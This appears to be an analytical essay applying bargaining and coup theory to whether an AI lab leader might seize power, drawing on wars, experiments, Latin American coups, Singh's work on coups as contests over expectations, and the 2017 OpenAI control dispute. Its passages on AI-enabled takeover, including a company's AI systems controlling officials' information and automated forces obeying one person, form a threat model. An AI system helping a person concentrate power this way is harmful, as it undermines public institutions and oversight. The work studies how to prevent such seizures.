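Many lab leaders would presumably refuse to seize power, whatever the odds, because it is wrong or illegal. The model can represent a weaker reluctance as a penalty that applies even if the seizure succeeds. In the example where a seizure is worth 0.30 and the leader holds 0.05, the leader would not gain by seizing power if breaking the law felt at least as bad as losing a quarter of the prize. A leader who would never consider a seizure needs no deal to prevent one. These scruples are probably the largest reason to expect fewer seizures than the model implies.

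Scruples are less reassuring when a leader thinks that any other controller would bring disaster, because that leader may come to see taking power as a duty. Baliga and Sjöström cite the economist Christopher Blattman's argument that pride or ideology can remove any hope of compromise. If neither side would accept a compromise, no deal exists that both prefer to fighting, so there is no failure to reach one for the theory to explain. A cause may also make it easier for a leader to recruit supporters, because it supplies the justifications that Davidson thinks they need.

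Leaders may also misjudge the odds. Suppose the true chance of success is 5 percent, but the leader believes it is 40 percent. With a quarter of the prize at risk, the leader demands at least 0.30 of the prize. A government that knows the true odds will concede no more than about 0.29, so an almost hopeless attempt goes ahead. Overconfidence therefore produces more attempts than the model predicts but not many more successes, while excessive caution produces fewer attempts. People who founded companies against long odds may tend to be overconfident, though they also learn from running a large company how often plans fail.

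### Paying someone not to seize power

Even if a government could identify a dangerous leader and find acceptable terms, it might have no right to offer them. Public office and control of the armed forces belong to the public, and officials hold them under rules that govern their transfer. An official who traded them for a promise not to break the law would be giving away something that wasn't theirs. Citizens might reasonably see little difference between such a deal and a successful seizure.

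Paying a leader not to seize control also rewards the leader for being a threat. If a fight would destroy a quarter of the prize, then in the bargaining model each 10-percentage-point increase in a leader's chance of success raises the minimum the leader would accept by 7.5% of the prize. A government known to pay by that formula would give every lab leader a reason to become more dangerous.

Jackson and Morelli find a similar effect in the choice of leaders. When countries can extract payments, citizens who would prefer peace may still gain by choosing a hawkish leader. In one version of their example, a leader with a bias of 3 collects 10 if the winner of a war could take 40 percent of the loser's wealth, but goes to war if the winner could take 60 percent. A leader with a bias of 2 avoids war in both cases, collecting 5 in the first and 10 in the second. Citizens do better on average with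 the more hawkish leader if they think the chance of the larger spoils is below 20 percent. Investors might choose an aggressive chief executive for the same reason, and would discover their mistake if AI turned out to be more valuable than they expected.

Money, like other concessions, can also strengthen the receiver. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid off Danish invaders. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a payment of 8 keeps the peace but a payment of 10 leads to war, because the extra money raises the receiver's chance of winning from about a half to three quarters.

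The argument for such payments is that a fight could kill people who had no say in the matter, and that governments sometimes grant amnesties to end a conflict. This is a serious argument in an emergency. Before an emergency arises, a government can do better by offering terms that don't depend on the threat, such as fair compensation for any company it nationalises and a proper hearing before it removes anyone. If it would offer the same terms to a leader who had no chance of seizing power, they can make peaceful life more attractive without rewarding anyone for becoming dangerous.

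Terms that pass this test may be worth much less than the model's upper limit. Suppose they could raise a leader's share to at most 0.15. If a seizure would put a quarter of the prize at risk and failure carried no penalty, that share would satisfy a leader whose chance of success is 20 percent or lower. No offer the government could properly make would satisfy a leader with a better chance, so the government would have to make a seizure harder.

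## What do real wars, experiments, coups and negotiations show?

Nobody has tried to seize control of transformative AI, so we have to judge the theory by how well it explains other conflicts. Wars and coups have real stakes, but historians can rarely be sure what each side expected. Experimenters know what they told their players, but the players risk only a few dollars. The founders of OpenAI once negotiated over control of a future AGI and left a long written record, though nobody used force.

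### Wars that better information didn't prevent

Powell accepts that private information matters, but he thinks political scientists have relied on it too heavily to explain war. In the standard model, two sides that knew everything about each other would never fight, however much one of them had to concede, yet real opponents sometimes fight because of what they have learned about each other.

His main example is the 1930s. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, was ready to believe that this was only a first step in an expansion eastwards, but he wasn't certain. Britain and France made growing concessions, as a government would if it didn't know its opponent's minimum and so started low and raised its offer until the opponent was satisfied. If private information had caused the war, Britain would have offered too little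 because it still didn't know what Hitler wanted. Instead, it grew surer of his aims and less willing to meet them. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

Perhaps Germany was the side that lacked information. Britain had backed down over Czechoslovakia, so Hitler might have expected it to back down over Poland. Powell grants that this fits the events of 1939 and the quiet months that followed, but he finds it much harder to explain Germany's air offensive and invasion plans of summer 1940 this way.

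Long civil wars are also hard to explain by disagreement about which side is stronger, because years of fighting should settle that question. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Wars between states are usually shorter. The 78 fought between 1816 and 1985 lasted about 15 months on average, and only six lasted five years or more. Powell cites Fearon's later work on civil wars, which found that after a few years both sides typically understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve. They may keep fighting because neither can trust a settlement.

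These figures are better evidence about why wars continue than about why they start, and Fearon thinks private information may explain the early phase of some civil wars. A seizure of power would probably succeed or fail within days, before anyone learned much from the fighting. Private information could therefore be a good explanation for a lab leader's attempt to seize power, even though it is a poor one for a ten-year insurgency.

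The 1930s are a more worrying precedent. Outside evaluators can help a government make the right offer, but they might also convince it that no offer it could accept would satisfy the leader, which would give it reason to act against the leader at once. This risk hardly justifies staying ignorant, since Britain would not have been safer if it had gone on underestimating Hitler. But a government that asks for better information should decide beforehand what it will do if the news is bad.

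### Do shifts in power make war more likely?

Many shifts in power end peacefully, so testing whether shifts cause war requires comparing those that led to war with those that didn't. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson did this in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). They estimated how the balance of power between states was likely to change and found that larger expected shifts made war more likely. In *Logics of War* (2013), Alex Weisiger argues that fear of a rising opponent explains many of the longest and deadliest wars, while wars that start from misplaced optimism tend to end sooner.

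Tests of whether expected shifts in power cause war face two problems. First, leaders act on the shift they expect, which researchers have to reconstruct from figures such as army sizes and economic output. Second, a successful preventive war stops the shift that prompted it. If a state with 40 percent of the power in a region is on course for 60 percent, and a neighbour attacks and keeps it at 40, the later records show a war but no shift. Researchers can reduce this problem by forecasting the shift only from what people could have known before the war, as Bell and Johnson tried to do, but these forecasts may still differ from what leaders believed.

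Both problems would be worse for an AI company, whose strength can change quickly and out of public view. The statistics support the general claim that expected decline is dangerous, but nobody can use them to estimate how large a shift would provoke a lab leader.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides who faces a shift in power, so researchers can compare players who face one with players who don't. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, designed bargaining experiments to separate the effects of private information from those of commitment problems. Conflict was much more common when players faced a commitment problem. But when power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference.

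The second result concerns players who were already bargaining under a shift in power, so it doesn't show that secrecy is harmless in general. Promises in that situation may be so hard to believe that further doubt about the opponent does little more damage. Secrecy might matter more when the balance of power is steady, but many people expect AI to change that balance rapidly. If the result carries over to AI, testing a company's models would do little to prevent a fight unless something also made promises about the future believable.

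In another experiment, Dustin Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), players divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed. They reached wasteful outcomes more often when the game was more likely to continue, even though people usually cooperate more when they expect to meet again. This matches Powell's model, in which patience, or placing more weight on the future, gives a leader with a fading advantage more reason to seize control.

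In a more hopeful result, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high fighting costs almost eliminated wars caused by power shifts, as long as the rising side made a large enough first offer. The leader whose chance of success falls from 0.5 this year to 0.2 next year illustrates why. Suppose the two sides will split whatever they save by avoiding a fight in later years, and next year's benefits are worth 90 percent as much as this year's.

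- If a fight would destroy 30 percent of the prize, seizing control is worth 3.5 to the leader and the later years of a deal are worth 2.61. The other side must hand over at least 0.89 of this year's prize to make up the difference.
- If a fight would destroy only 10 percent, seizing control is worth 4.5 and the later years are worth 2.07. The gap is 2.43, but this year's whole prize is only 1, so no first offer is large enough.

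Even in the first case, a real government would find it very hard to give up 89 percent of anything, because unlike players in a laboratory, it has voters to answer to.

The experimenter sets the payoffs, which is a more serious weakness than the small stakes because the theory's predictions depend on how the payoffs compare, not on how large they are. The experiments show that people respond to a commitment problem roughly as the theory predicts, but they can't show that a lab leader and a government face one. To connect the experiments to history, Quek studied Japan's decisions before the Pacific War, when an American oil embargo was weakening Japan month by month, and found that the historical evidence agreed with the experimental results. Quek's earlier dissertation, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), also examined other wars in East Asia.

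### Coups against promises that won't last

Coups are closer to the lab leader's case than wars are, because the people who attempt them already hold positions inside the system. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled coups in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), partly to explain why some Latin American countries kept switching between democracy and dictatorship. Powell lists their work among several models in which large, rapid shifts in power lead to wasteful conflict.

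In one model of coups, a poor majority governs and taxes the rich. In most years the rich can't overthrow the government, but a crisis such as a recession occasionally gives them a chance. The majority can cut taxes while the danger lasts, but everyone knows that it will raise them again afterwards, so the rich may stage a coup while they can.

In a simplified example, the country's income is 1 a year. The rich earn 0.6 of it before tax and keep 0.3 after tax in an ordinary year. One year in ten, they can stage a coup that is certain to succeed. It would end these taxes for good but permanently destroy a tenth of everyone's income. The discount factor is again 0.9.

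- A coup is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4 to the rich.
- If the majority cancels taxes in every dangerous year, the rich get 0.6 now and an average of 0.33 a year afterwards. That is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 3.3 = 3.57, so they stage the coup.
- A permanent tax cut that left the rich 0.57 a year would be worth 5.7 to them. The majority would keep 0.43 a year, compared with 0.36 after a coup.

Both sides would prefer a permanent tax cut, but the majority can't commit to keeping it. As in Paine's model, temporary concessions fail because the threat is rare. If the rich could stage a coup in at least 78 percent of years, they would get tax cuts so often that a coup would no longer be worthwhile.

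For a lab leader, the dangerous year might come when the lab has a brief technical lead, or when the government depends on the company in a national emergency. Officials might respond by dropping an investigation or delaying a new rule. Like the temporary tax cut in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, such favours may be worth too little to prevent a coup. The model also implies that a leader who expects to lose more in ordinary times has more to gain from a coup, so heavy taxes on AI profits could increase the danger even if they were fair. The comparison is loose, though, because the rich in the model are a whole class with allies in the army, while a lab leader may have few allies outside the company.

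The evidence suggests that conflict over who gets what is one of several routes to a coup. In *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined the democracies that broke down between 1980 and 2000 and found that such conflict between elites and the masses drove fewer than a third of the breakdowns. A government that concentrated on a lab leader's wealth might similarly miss a motive unrelated to money.

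### Coups as a contest over expectations

Acemoglu and Robinson explain why someone might want a coup, but they say little about how coups succeed. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied this in *Seizing Power* (2014), using interviews with people involved in Ghana's coups and data on attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000. He argues that most soldiers want to avoid fighting their own colleagues and to end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. Singh rejects the ideas that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger force wins, or like an election, in which soldiers back the side they prefer.

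Coup plotters try to convince everyone that they have already won, which is why they so often go first to the radio station. Senior officers succeed more often than junior ones, partly because they already control how the rest of the army learns what is happening. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed even though the plotters included the heads of the army, the police and the KGB. Television showed them looking nervous, and Boris Yeltsin defied them from the top of a tank, so officers could see that the result was still open.

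If Singh is right, nobody can find p by counting a leader's supporters and machines. Suppose an attempt would have an 80 percent chance of success if most people expected it to work, and a 10 percent chance if most expected it to fail. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize, the leader would accept no less than 0.64 of the prize in the first case and 0.08 in the second. A single convincing announcement could move the leader from one case to the other, and that shift would be far larger and faster than the 25 percentage points that Powell's condition allows.

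A lab leader would start at a disadvantage, since hardly anyone expects a company executive to command soldiers or police. But a company whose systems gave officials their news and advice might control the modern equivalent of the radio station. The government therefore has a reason to keep ways for its officers to reach each other that don't depend on the company. It should also be careful about bargaining in public, because treating a lab leader as the state's equal might make people more willing to obey the leader later.

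OpenAI had a small, peaceful contest of this kind in November 2023, when its board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman returned five days later after employees protested, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The directors had the formal power to dismiss him, but that power had little effect once the staff refused to go along. Nobody attempted a coup, and the employees may have just thought the board was wrong. Even so, a board that wants to restrain a leader needs staff who expect its decision to stand.

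Singh's evidence comes from human forces, whose members could hesitate, watch each other and change sides. Automated forces that obeyed one person would not have to coordinate on which side to back, so the history of human coups would be a poor guide to the odds that a coup using them would succeed.

### The 2017 negotiation over OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Elon Musk as its main funder. In the summer of 2017, Musk and his co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars. They discussed creating a for-profit company and spent several weeks arguing about who would control it.

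Much of the record comes from OpenAI (2024), which published a set of emails and messages in response to a lawsuit by Musk. OpenAI chose what to include, so this is one litigant's version of events. Other emails became public through the case, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails from both sources. The founders also testified at a trial in 2026, nearly nine years after the events and with billions of dollars at stake.

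Altman testified that Musk first demanded 90 percent of OpenAI's equity, according to Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial* (2026). Altman said the figure later came down but was always a majority. At a meeting in August, according to Reuters' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026), Musk said he deserved a majority because of his business experience and needed 80 billion dollars for a city on Mars. Brockman testified that Musk rejected an ownership plan, saying "I decline", then walked out and said he would withhold new funding. In early September Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, wrote that Musk seemed unwilling to negotiate on holding 50 to 60 percent.

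In an email in mid-September, Musk proposed that he appoint four directors and that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to about 12 members, or perhaps 16, at which size Musk would have a quarter of the votes. He added that if everyone else they had invited to join opposed them, they should probably lose.

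Musk's four directors could outvote the other three, but a single new director would end their majority. However, his plan required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new member, so his four appointees could block anyone they didn't want. The email also set no deadline for expanding the board, so the plan allowed Musk to give up control but didn't oblige him to.

On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they should have raised this earlier. They offered to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire. But they feared that Musk would keep absolute control as the company approached AGI, "despite current intent to the contrary". Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because the company would matter far more than any individual once it was close to AGI.

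Musk answered the same afternoon that he had had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, and added, "Discussions are over." By the time Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit, the talks on a for-profit company had collapsed.

### What each side says happened

Musk says his control of OpenAI was always going to be temporary. He compared the plan to his stake in Tesla, which fell from a majority to about 15 percent as other investors joined (Ortutay 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*). He also thought initial control was reasonable for someone "providing almost all the money" (Bloomberg, *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*). He testified that his co-founders went back on their agreement and really wanted as much of the company as possible for themselves (Bloomberg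 2026, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*).

Altman agreed that Musk had described his control as temporary, but testified that Musk would not sign a contract saying so. Altman also testified that when the others asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* that Brockman recalled Musk saying people needed to know he was in charge. They also report that each camp accused the other of trying to take control.

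The co-founders also had mixed motives. In their September email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from pressing Musk about control. In a 2017 diary entry used as evidence at the trial, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. By 2026 his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion.

Musk also had reason to doubt the others' promises. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), in October 2017 he wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time, and agreeing not to recruit its staff. They never accepted. In November Brockman wrote in his notes that he didn't want to commit to the nonprofit because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a B-corp was the kind of for-profit company they had discussed).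 He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". OpenAI published the notes to show that nobody had deceived Musk, but they also support his doubts.

Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. The others rejected this, and he left the board in February 2018. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and Musk founded a rival, xAI, in 2023. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he had funded.

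In May 2026 a nine-person jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. The jurors answered only the questions about time limits and did not decide the allegations themselves (The Decoder, 2026), so the verdict is not evidence for either side's account of 2017.

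### Why did the talks fail?

The email of 20 September describes a commitment problem almost exactly. Sutskever and Brockman feared that success would change what Musk wanted, at a point when their threat to leave would no longer restrain him. They didn't accuse him of lying about his plans.

However, unlike Fearon's states, the founders could have signed a contract that ended Musk's majority on a fixed date, and a court could have enforced it, at least while AGI was still far off. If Altman's testimony is accurate, Musk was unwilling to make such a commitment. A founder who meant to give up control would have lost little by signing, so the refusal gave the others some evidence about his intentions, though not conclusive evidence. OpenAI says Musk felt he had been burned before by not having full control, and he may have wanted to keep his options open until he knew who the new investors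 would be.

Indivisibility explains less, because shares and board seats can be split in many ways, and Musk's own plan split them. Sutskever and Brockman thought the founders could find another structure in which nobody could become a dictator. The chief executive job was harder to share, and both Musk and Altman wanted it. Brockman's testimony suggests Musk may also have valued being in charge for its own sake.

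Personal distrust clearly played a part, and it went in several directions. The senders of the September email also told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement and didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. In the theory's terms, this is private information about motives. The distrust probably made the commitment problem worse, since people who trust each other will sometimes accept a promise that nobody can enforce.

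The co-founders may also have come to prefer working without Musk to any terms he would accept, in which case no deal was possible. The breakdown did cause some immediate trouble. OpenAI says the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs when Musk withheld money. But the company was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial, so we can't assume its other founders lost by refusing.

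One case isn't enough to choose between these readings, and this one lacked the central feature of a seizure, because nobody took anything by force. Musk asked for control, didn't get it and left. Nobody had an AI system that could help them take control by force, and OpenAI had only 55 employees in July 2017. The episode shows that people building AGI worried early on that a leader might not give up control, but nearly agreed to Musk's terms anyway. Brockman and Sutskever said they had been ready to set aside the question of who would control AGI because they were satisfied with their equity.
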